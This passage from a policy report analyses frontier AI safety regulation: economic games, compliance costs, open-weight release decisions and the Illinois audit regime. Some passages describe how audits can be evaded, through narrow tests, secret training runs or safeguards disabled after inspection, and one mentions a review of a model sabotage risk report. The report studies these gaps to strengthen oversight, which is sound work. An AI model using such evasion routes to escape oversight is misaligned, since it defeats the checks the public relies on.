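A law then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, which is below the product's current safety level. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to make up any shortfall, so it invests nothing. The specialist brings the product from 0 to exactly 0.49 and barely breaks even, leaving the product slightly less safe than it was before the law.

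The table keeps the even split and compares several rules.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

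In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by a quarter at the lower end. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such range exists for every split that gives both players a share. They find the same fall from 0.50 to 0.49 when the players bargain over the split after learning of the law.

A strict rule for the specialist alone achieves high safety, but the developer takes all the profit, and a slightly higher cost would drive the specialist out. A rule for the developer alone makes the developer worse off and gives the specialist no reason to do more than before. With rules for both, safety doubles and each earns more than it would without a law. They could not reach this result through a promise alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this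 is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In his game, one provider serves several competing firms, and safety depends on how much training data the firms collect to prevent accidents. The provider invests before it negotiates fees, so if it cut its safety spending, the firms would have to spend more on safety and would pay the provider less. A minimum standard for the firms never reduces the provider's investment, and no rule backfires. Whether weak rules backfire therefore seems to depend on when the parties agree on a price and whether the developer is paid for safety.

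Tsoy also considers an audit that forces the provider to meet a minimum level of safety investment. This requirement never lowers total safety, but it may not raise it. If the firms are already adding their own safety data, they cut back as the provider does more, and the total stays the same until the provider's contribution exceeds what the firms wanted. A very strict standard could make the provider leave the market. Tsoy assumes that the audit works perfectly and excludes catastrophic risks, so his results apply better to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice than to one that helps with a pathogen.

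Open weights change these safety games in two ways. A developer that gives its model away has no share of the specialist's revenue, so δ is close to zero. In Laufer and colleagues' game it would then invest nothing in safety with or without a rule for specialists, and there would be nothing left to backfire. Only a rule for the developer could change its behaviour. (A real open developer may still invest for the sake of its reputation or its other products.)

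The other change is that a downstream modifier can make an open model less safe, whereas in both games downstream players can only add to the developer's work. California's law is almost the reverse of the rule that backfires, since its duties fall on the original developer. That avoids the free-riding in Laufer and colleagues' example, but it doesn't stop the modifier from undoing the developer's work.

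### What the games leave out

Three of the four games have a single general-purpose developer, and Xu and colleagues' game has an incumbent and one rival. The real market has several closed leaders and many open competitors, including Chinese ones that a US state would struggle to fine. Suppose California raised the cost of running a closed model and its developer tried to pass some of that cost on to customers. The specialist in Qiu and colleagues' game has no other supplier, but a real one could download Kimi or Qwen. Foreign competition therefore limits how much of the cost a developer can pass on, and makes a costly rule more likely to move customers to a developer outside its reach.

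Competition could also change a company's reasons for releasing weights. A company that is behind may release them to push down the leader's prices or to sell something else, as Nvidia does with chips. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes another benefit, which is that a developer can improve its next model by learning from what outsiders do with the current one. The reputational reward ε could represent some of these gains, but Qiu and colleagues hold it constant, while a company's need for allies changes with its market position.

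Treating openness as one number also simplifies it. *Unbundling AI Openness* points out that a model can have open weights but closed training data, or clear documentation but tight limits on use. A developer could move from 0.4 to 0.5 on an openness scale by improving its documentation, without coming any closer to releasing its weights. If developers responded this way, a law that rewarded higher scores would produce more documentation but no more releases of weights.

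Qiu and colleagues compare their results with some real models and find that better-performing models tend to have more closed components. This fits the game, but the same pattern would appear if the richest companies built the best models and happened to prefer secrecy. Their data also label Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed, although anyone can download the weights of both. The comparison is too rough to estimate p, δ or ε.

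### Predictions that could be checked

Qiu and colleagues' game predicts that developers will do just enough to qualify for an exemption. No developer should stop just short of qualifying, since a small change would remove the whole cost. The EU rules provide a fairly good test, because the exemption matters mainly for models below the systemic-risk threshold. If the exemption affects decisions, developers of models below that threshold should drop disqualifying licence terms, such as separate agreements for large users, more often than developers of models above it. Similar changes in both groups would suggest another cause.

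Researchers could also measure the learning effect in Xu and colleagues' game with an experiment the paper proposes. They would give similar teams different amounts of experience with one model, then ask each team to adapt either that model or a rival's to a new task. If inexperienced teams needed 100 hours with the original model and experienced ones needed 80, the gain from experience would be 100/80 − 1, or 25%. If the experienced teams were also 25% more efficient with the rival's model, their knowledge would be fully transferable and the openness trap would be very unlikely. Records of fees and customer switching before and after a disclosure rule would offer a second check, as long as the rule actually made models easier to adapt.

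If a weak safety rule applies only to companies that deploy AI, developers make their base models less safe in Laufer and colleagues' game, but do at least as much safety work as before in Tsoy's. Safety budgets are usually private, but evaluators could test these predictions by running the same tests on successive base models before deployers add safeguards. They could then compare developers whose customers fall under the rule with developers whose customers don't.

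## Evidence on compliance costs and market position

The economic models treat compliance cost as a variable, and there are few real figures for its value. Official estimates mostly count what governments will spend on enforcement rather than what developers will spend on compliance. Better evidence comes from older regulation, which researchers have had years to study, and from AI companies' decisions since 2025 about whether to release their model weights.

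### Official estimates and regulator fees

California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 financial year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some outside consultants, according to a legislative analysis reproduced by GovBuddy. The forecast was for a slightly different law, under which the department would receive the incident reports. The final law gives that job to the Office of Emergency Services. The money comes from general taxation, not from developers.

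The same analysis quotes SB 53's sponsors, who wrote that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies" and very little on large ones, compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. Sponsors have an interest in saying this, but the claim about large companies is plausible, since New York's legislature also found that the major developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks. The claim about smaller companies is slightly wrong, because frontier developers with little revenue still have some duties.

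The best-known official figures for the EU come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that a company selling an average high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. These figures are for products such as hiring software. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the figures can't be used to estimate a frontier developer's costs.

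In New York and Illinois, large frontier developers will pay for the regulator. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* divides the state's direct and indirect costs of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares". Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has a similar rule but adds any deficit from earlier years, so a company that has just become large might help pay for a shortfall from before the law covered it. Neither text sets an amount or a method for calculating shares.

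How the state divides the cost of administering the law affects whether larger developers have an advantage. Suppose that the law costs $2 million a year to administer, as California's Department of Justice expected, and that five developers split the bill equally. Each pays $400,000, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 0.08% for one with $500 million. If the state divides the bill in proportion to revenue instead, every company pays the same percentage and larger companies gain no advantage.

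Developers' costs could grow. New York's new office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 and was still recruiting, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly recovered through fees, assessments and penalties. If, for example, five companies split $30 million equally, each would pay $6 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment in California in response.

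### The price of an audit

The independent audit is probably the most expensive duty in the three state laws, but it has no market price yet because Illinois will not require the first audits until 2028. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work, according to the local radio station My Rewind 93.5, but he did not give a price.

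The price of an audit will depend mostly on its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects across a whole company, with deep access to private information and checks that continue as systems change. This would require specialists in several fields for most of the year. An annual review of whether a company followed its own safety framework would be much cheaper, and Illinois could accept something closer to this narrower review. Early prices may also be high because few firms have experience of this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay to 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise.

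### How fixed costs favour size

Suppose complying with all these rules costs any developer $5 million a year: $3 million for ten staff at $300,000 each and $2 million for an audit. The figure is invented, but any fixed cost would take up a larger share of revenue at a developer that earns less.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if everyone pays | Share of revenue with a $500 million threshold |
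|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| Just under $500 million | 1% | Close to zero |
| $50 million | 10% | Close to zero |

Without a threshold, the smallest company pays 400 times as large a share of its revenue in compliance costs as the largest company. The threshold removes most of this disadvantage for the smallest company. The heaviest burden then falls on the company that has just crossed the threshold, which pays 40 times as large a share as the largest company.

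A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If a company keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $20 million in sales to cover a $5 million cost. A company that expects revenue between $500 million and $520 million would therefore earn more by stopping at $500 million. It might delay some sales until January, since the laws count revenue from the previous calendar year. Splitting into two affiliated companies would not help, because the laws combine affiliates' revenue.

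For AI developers this incentive is probably weak. A company that grows from $300 million one year to $600 million the next skips the range where limiting growth would save money, and few founders would turn down growth to avoid a $5 million bill. The incentive is stronger in the EU, where the threshold is based on training computation, with no exception for low revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the systemic-risk duties by using slightly less computation. If those duties cost $5 million, it would save a tenth of its revenue and give up very little performance.

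It may also be more informative to compare compliance costs with training budgets than with revenue. SB 53's author said the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. For a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million training budget, a $5 million compliance cost would be 10% of revenue but less than 2% of the training budget. Investors willing to fund the training run would probably fund compliance as well.

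### Audits of small listed companies

The closest precedent for a mandatory audit with a size exemption is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on that assessment. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the outside opinion, and in 2012 it gave newly listed companies a temporary exemption.

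Small companies complained about the cost from the start. A 2006 study by the US Government Accountability Office, as reported by Fox News, found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. These figures cover the whole audit fee, and small companies would pay proportionally more for any audit, so the ratio of nearly nine to one doesn't measure how much the act added.

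GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) comes closer to measuring the added cost by following 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. They also rose by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared, and by $47,000 the year after. GAO also found that, after controlling for revenue, fees were 19% higher for non-exempt companies than for exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all listed companies.

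The first years were much more expensive. GAO cites an estimate that audit fees rose by more than 50% for companies that became subject to the rule between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for those already subject to it. In 2007 regulators replaced the auditing standard with one that required fewer procedures. The Illinois audit may also be expensive at first, while auditors work out what the job involves.

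Companies subject to the act pay for internal compliance work as well as auditors' fees. GAO reports the results of a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of more than 500 people at these companies. Companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal work, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, while spending $1.8 million would take 0.018% at one with $10 billion. Costs rise with company size, but far more slowly than revenue, so treating them as fixed is a reasonable approximation.

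There is also evidence that companies respond to the $75 million threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies with reason to stay below it invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable companies. According to Fox News, a RAND study found that more small companies had given up their stock-market listing because of the higher costs.

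The exemption also has drawbacks. Investors know less about exempt companies, and several studies that GAO reviewed found that newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties had to sell their shares at a larger discount. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In 2014–2016, small exempt companies and comparable non-exempt ones corrected material errors in their accounts at similar rates (2.5% and 2.7% a year), but the rate for newly listed exempt companies was 4%. The newly listed companies are also younger, which could explain the difference. When Congress considered extending the exemption to companies with up to $250 million in shares, Securities and Exchange Commission staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify weaker protection for investors, according to Claims Journal (2011).

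Sarbanes–Oxley is good evidence that audit costs burden smaller companies more and that audit prices eventually stabilize, but not that the Illinois audit will hurt start-ups, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must have one. For a company at that threshold, an extra $219,000 would be about 0.04% of revenue, so a frontier AI audit could cost many times more and still be affordable. However, AI auditors lack the large profession and decades of established rules that financial auditors had.

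Like a newly listed company, an exempt AI start-up might also find that its exemption makes it harder to win trust. Banks and hospitals may come to expect an audit summary from any company that supplies their models. The start-up could then buy an audit voluntarily, so the exemption would let it choose whether to pay for one but might not save it money.

### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows another way a rule can help large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, before and after that date. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest, so a standard measure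 of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

Another study found a larger and more lasting effect on small companies. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

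The study of websites is more relevant to AI because it describes a choice by business customers. A website owner could be liable for what a supplier did with visitors' data, so a well-known supplier must have seemed safer. The state AI laws do not make customers liable in a similar way, so they give customers less reason to switch to a big developer. The EU AI Act is closer to the GDPR, because companies that build products on a general-purpose model can have their own duties and need documents from the model's developer. An open developer that supplies little documentation could lose those customers even if the law exempts it from supplying more.

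The GDPR figures should not carry over to rules for frontier AI. The GDPR applied to almost any business that handled Europeans' data, including people who made apps in their spare time and might give up if faced with a few days of legal work. Frontier models are not spare-time projects. The fall in the number of apps would be better evidence of what could happen under a rule that covered everyone who fine-tunes a model.

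### Release decisions since 2025

The record does not show a simple decline in companies' willingness to publish weights as disclosure rules arrived, although a decline would be expected if the rules discouraged open release.

Meta had been the leading American open developer, with its Llama models. By August 2025 it had delayed its largest one, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, reports that Meta gave "novel safety concerns" as its reason. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, then published Muse Spark Open in October while keeping Muse Wonder closed.

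OpenAI became slightly more open in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the best closed ones, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Chinese companies kept publishing strong open-weight models, although Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max. Amazon released Ergo and cited customer demand.

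The timing suggests that regulation did not drive Meta's decisions. Meta was discussing closed models before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It returned to publishing weights after that law had been in force for nine months, and after the EU had gained the power to impose fines and Illinois had passed its audit requirement. The reported federal exemption for open models was probably too small a benefit to matter much.

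The content of the rules supports the same conclusion. Meta counts as a large frontier developer under all three states' laws whether or not it publishes weights, so closing a model does not exempt it from the heavier duties. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon each released some weights and withheld others under the same laws. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed even though American states would have had difficulty collecting a fine from the company for either an open or a closed release.

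Commercial incentives explain this pattern better. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how, once weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A developer with the best model can charge much more than that, so it has a strong reason to keep the weights private. A developer whose model is behind the leaders has less income to lose by releasing them.

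Safety concerns could produce the same pattern, because a model at the frontier has both the least familiar risks and the highest price. Older models help separate the two explanations. If marginal risk were the only obstacle, a closed developer could publish an old flagship once open models had caught up with it, which takes only months by the earlier estimates. The Manhattan Institute observes that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation, which is mainly a commercial concern. This evidence is not conclusive, since an old model could still be more dangerous than its open rivals in a particular field, such as biology.

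Regulation may have affected companies through their expectations, which is harder to see in the dates. AI Frontiers points to repeated bills in Congress that would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models, and to state proposals to make developers liable for what others do with their models. A company planning years ahead might hesitate to build its business on open weights if it thought such laws might pass. Even on this account, though, the main threats to open developers are liability and licensing, not disclosure. The commentary accepts that the government could require outside evaluations before release and a documented release decision, and calls these obligations "relatively straightforward".

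### Do large closed companies want rules that protect them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Critics of frontier AI laws suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic support regulation because it will hold back smaller and open rivals. AI Frontiers notes that both companies lobbied for developer licensing and for export controls on frontier models. It also argues that courts and agencies judge open developers by customs that come mainly from closed companies.

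Critics can also point to Illinois. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. On the recommendation of Anthropic and others, legislators amended the bill to clarify who could perform an audit and what it should include, protect private information, and delay the requirement until 2028. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three state laws on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

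Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told an Illinois committee that the audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. He also said that small companies building on open-source models could meet the definition of a frontier developer. Both objections are weak against the law as written, because it has a revenue threshold and probably excludes companies that only fine-tune a model.

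His argument about the future is better. He said that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and the laws do not adjust the figure for growth or inflation. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. Some of those models will belong to companies that have only just become large, and these companies bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue.

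SB 315 would be a poor way to keep out start-ups, though, because it imposes costs on its own supporters and on equally large rivals such as Google and Meta, and spares nearly everyone else. The companies said they wanted a common national standard. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws substitute for a federal one. A single set of rules costs less to follow than fifty, and companies that already publish safety frameworks have less to change. These reasons are also self-interested, but they do not depend on harming competitors.

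The industry was also divided over regulation. TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce were among the groups that opposed SB 53 in its final weeks, while three advocacy organisations sponsored it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund for candidates friendly to AI (Fortune (2025) reported its launch). By April 2026 the firm's two founders had given $25 million and the fund had more than $51 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Brockman's funding and OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 look inconsistent, unless the aim of both is light, uniform rules.

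Companies with an interest in open models lobby just as hard. Meta launched a super PAC in September 2025 to fight state technology bills it considered too burdensome (Axios, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, 2025). Nvidia helped lead the 2026 campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models. These companies would profit from an exemption for open weights, so a rule that favours open developers could also result from regulatory capture.

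A more convincing version of the charge is that the big companies support these laws because they are mild. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the requirements are modest for technology on this scale, and he worries that they could become the long-term norm instead of a first step. On this view, a company like OpenAI gives up very little by supporting SB 315 and makes something like California's proposed commission less likely. The evidence so far fits this better than the claim that the laws shut out small competitors, although a company that sincerely wanted a first step would have behaved much the same.

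Legislators can limit the advantage to big companies by attaching conditions to the legal protections those companies request. The leading laboratories have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This condition would support competitors that the cooperation might otherwise harm. It would also make open release depend on reliable evaluations.

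## How a mandatory audit works

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit, in which an outside auditor will mainly check whether the company met its legal duties and followed its own safety framework. Two federal proposals from 2026 more directly address whether a company's models are safe.

### The Illinois audit from start to finish

The duty to hire an auditor starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would need an auditor by April 1. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed requires companies to retain an auditor every year but sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

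The company chooses its auditor, who needs no licence or state approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that regularly works with such experts could qualify. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the act does not define. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The act sets no waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer, and does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting services to a company it audits.

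The audit covers the duties in one section of the Illinois act, including the safety framework, the release reports, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor examines them only where the company has made commitments about them in its framework. A federal standard can replace the Illinois act only if it requires audits of incident reporting, although the act does not clearly require such audits.

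The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It may limit note-taking, forbid copies and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the models themselves, so if an auditor argued that a competent audit needs both, a reluctant company could disagree.

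The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
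- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact the report on the same grounds as its other published documents. The auditor does not have to confirm that the summary is fair or that the redactions are justified.

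The act allows the company to redact the report even when officials ask to see it. But it also exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests they may still obtain a full copy another way, such as through an investigation.

A company that skips the audit faces a fine. An unfavourable opinion does not itself lead to a fine, but a report that describes broken promises gives the attorney general evidence for a case. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer narrow audits and mild wording.

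### How an unsafe model could pass

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to guard against biological weapons by giving each model 200 written questions about pathogens before release and withholding any model that answers more than 80% correctly. A new model answers 148 correctly, or 74%. The responsible executive approves the release, and the company publishes an accurate summary of the result.

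The auditor checks the raw answers, confirms that staff tested the version the company released, and finds that the executive's approval is dated before the launch, so the company has complied with its framework.

Suppose another team gives the model to 20 beginners and asks them to complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Twelve succeed, compared with three of 20 who have only ordinary tools. The company followed its rules but chose a poor test, because the written test measured textbook knowledge while the danger came from the model's ability to work out why an experiment had failed.

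A company with a harmless model could still miss the 30-day deadline for publishing a change to its framework, and the auditor would have to consider whether that was a material deviation.

The ban on false statements brings the Illinois audit closer to assessing safety. If the developer in the example had also announced that its model could not help novices, the auditor would have to consider whether that statement was materially false or misleading. This could require examining the test itself. But a developer that relied on a common type of test could probably use the act's good-faith exception.

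Cooley expects AI auditors to judge model safety and the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards. Some may, but the act requires only an opinion on compliance and an assessment of internal controls. An audit this narrow can still catch a company that skipped a promised test to meet a launch date, but it is much less useful when the company's promises were inadequate.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and dozens of co-authors, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor sees more evidence and takes less on trust. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and stand to gain from demand for audits, but the scheme is useful whether or not the law requires an audit.

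| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements, including those about training |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | More of the system's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
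| 3: high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any relevant process or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would not rule out an ability that takes more skill to draw out, or a more dangerous model that the company never mentioned.

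*Frontier AI Auditing* describes level 1 as the peak of current practice because, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Among the first audits at this level, it counts a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR saw an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois does not require its auditors to do this. (Some laboratories have since agreed to give evaluators closer access.)

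At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the audited model is the one customers use, and ask staff whether decisions follow the written policy. They can detect when a company has been careless or has published only its best results, but they could still miss a determined fraud.

The co-authors propose level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies because it would greatly reduce reliance on the company's word and would not require new verification technology. They expected it to become possible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as AI no more than a year behind the best.

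They suggest, as an illustration, that the leading group could include any company that had produced a system within three months of the best in the past year. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, so Moonshot AI would belong to this group even though it is an open developer.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet practical, mainly because an auditor has to be sure that it hasn't missed anything important. An employee could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or a company could train a second model in secret. To rule this out, auditors would need a reliable account of how the company used its computing power, and the tools for this are immature. They would also need continuous monitoring, because a company can disable a safeguard moments after an inspection. The more an auditor sees, the more secrets it could leak, a problem familiar from arms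 control. The proposal describes level 4 as good enough to verify a treaty between the US and China.

The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The Illinois act does not specify an audit level. Its access provision could support a level 2 audit, but an auditor who only read documents and never ran a model might still comply. Readers will have to judge how far to trust the auditor's opinion from the report's description of its methods, if the company has not redacted too much of that description.

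### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor that depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the audit's result. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result but does not address auditors' reliance on future work from the same client.

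One remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Benchmarks in other fields are often 10% or 15% of annual fees. Those levels would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15%. A firm that specializes in frontier AI would have to take on other work, or the limit would have to be higher.

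Another option is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. The paper suggests insurers, customers in high-risk industries, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but a policy normally caps what they pay. An insurer with a $500 million cap would lose no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it has less reason than the public to prevent the worst cases. A levy avoids this problem, although somebody would still have to choose the auditor. The paper doesn't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

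A developer that hires and pays its own auditor can shop for a lenient one. In Illinois, it can dismiss a strict auditor after one year and hire a milder one the next. Standard contracts would help by giving every auditor the same access and right to report. A public body would also help if it inspected auditors' work, had a second auditor repeat some of it, and withdrew the credentials of those who performed badly. The US has had such a body for financial auditors since the reforms that followed Enron, but Illinois has not created one for AI.

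### Few auditors and unsettled standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. It estimates that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, has 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff. Conventional security auditors are easier to find, but they may have little experience with dangers specific to AI.

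The simplest remedy is for a lead auditor to hire specialists, such as a biosafety group, and take responsibility for the whole report. The paper also proposes accreditation and extra training for academics. Former laboratory employees are another source of expertise, but many own shares in their old companies. The paper would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, while letting others with shares work in limited roles if they disclosed their holdings. Illinois requires disclosure of individual conflicts, but its ban refers to the auditor as an organisation.

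Small auditors may also fear lawsuits. A company could sue after a critical report lowered its share price, and even a weak claim might ruin a nonprofit with 20 employees. Legal protection would encourage auditors to take difficult cases, but too much protection would give them less reason to be careful. One proposal is therefore to protect only auditors who follow good practice.

Auditing standards are an even harder problem, because frontier AI has no detailed standard that everyone accepts. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning in finance. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has recommended a baseline called AEF-1 that covers independence, access and disclosure, among other things. AEF-1 can make audits more comparable, but it cannot determine how much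 help with a pathogen a model can give before the risk is unacceptable.

The EU has faced a similar problem under its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits. The platforms choose and pay the auditors. EU rules are stricter than those in Illinois because they restrict related consulting work and prevent a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, including EY, which audited Meta and Google.

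Some of the platforms' duties were easy to check, such as publishing a report on time. Others were much vaguer, such as the requirement that measures against systemic risks be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor has to choose benchmarks before it can give an opinion on whether measures meet that requirement, and two competent auditors might choose differently. AI auditors would face the same difficulty if they moved from checking compliance to assessing safety.

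The EU's experience also suggests that audits don't replace a regulator that has its own investigators. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against X, formerly Twitter, in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

### Findings that go out of date

Suppose an Illinois auditor finishes a report in March 2029. In April the company releases a new model, and in June it loosens a filter on an old one. If the next report comes out in March 2030, the public will have relied for most of a year on an opinion about systems that had changed.

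*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An annual review may be enough for governance and safety culture, while a new model or a serious incident should trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would track the behaviour of hosted models, which can change daily. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as a model version and its filters, and the finding would lapse or be downgraded when those conditions changed.

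No consensus exists on how much a system must change before an audit finding no longer applies. If every small update counted, companies would need constant re-audits, but a loose rule could let small updates add up to a very different system without a new audit. Illinois requires only the annual audit.

### Two federal proposals

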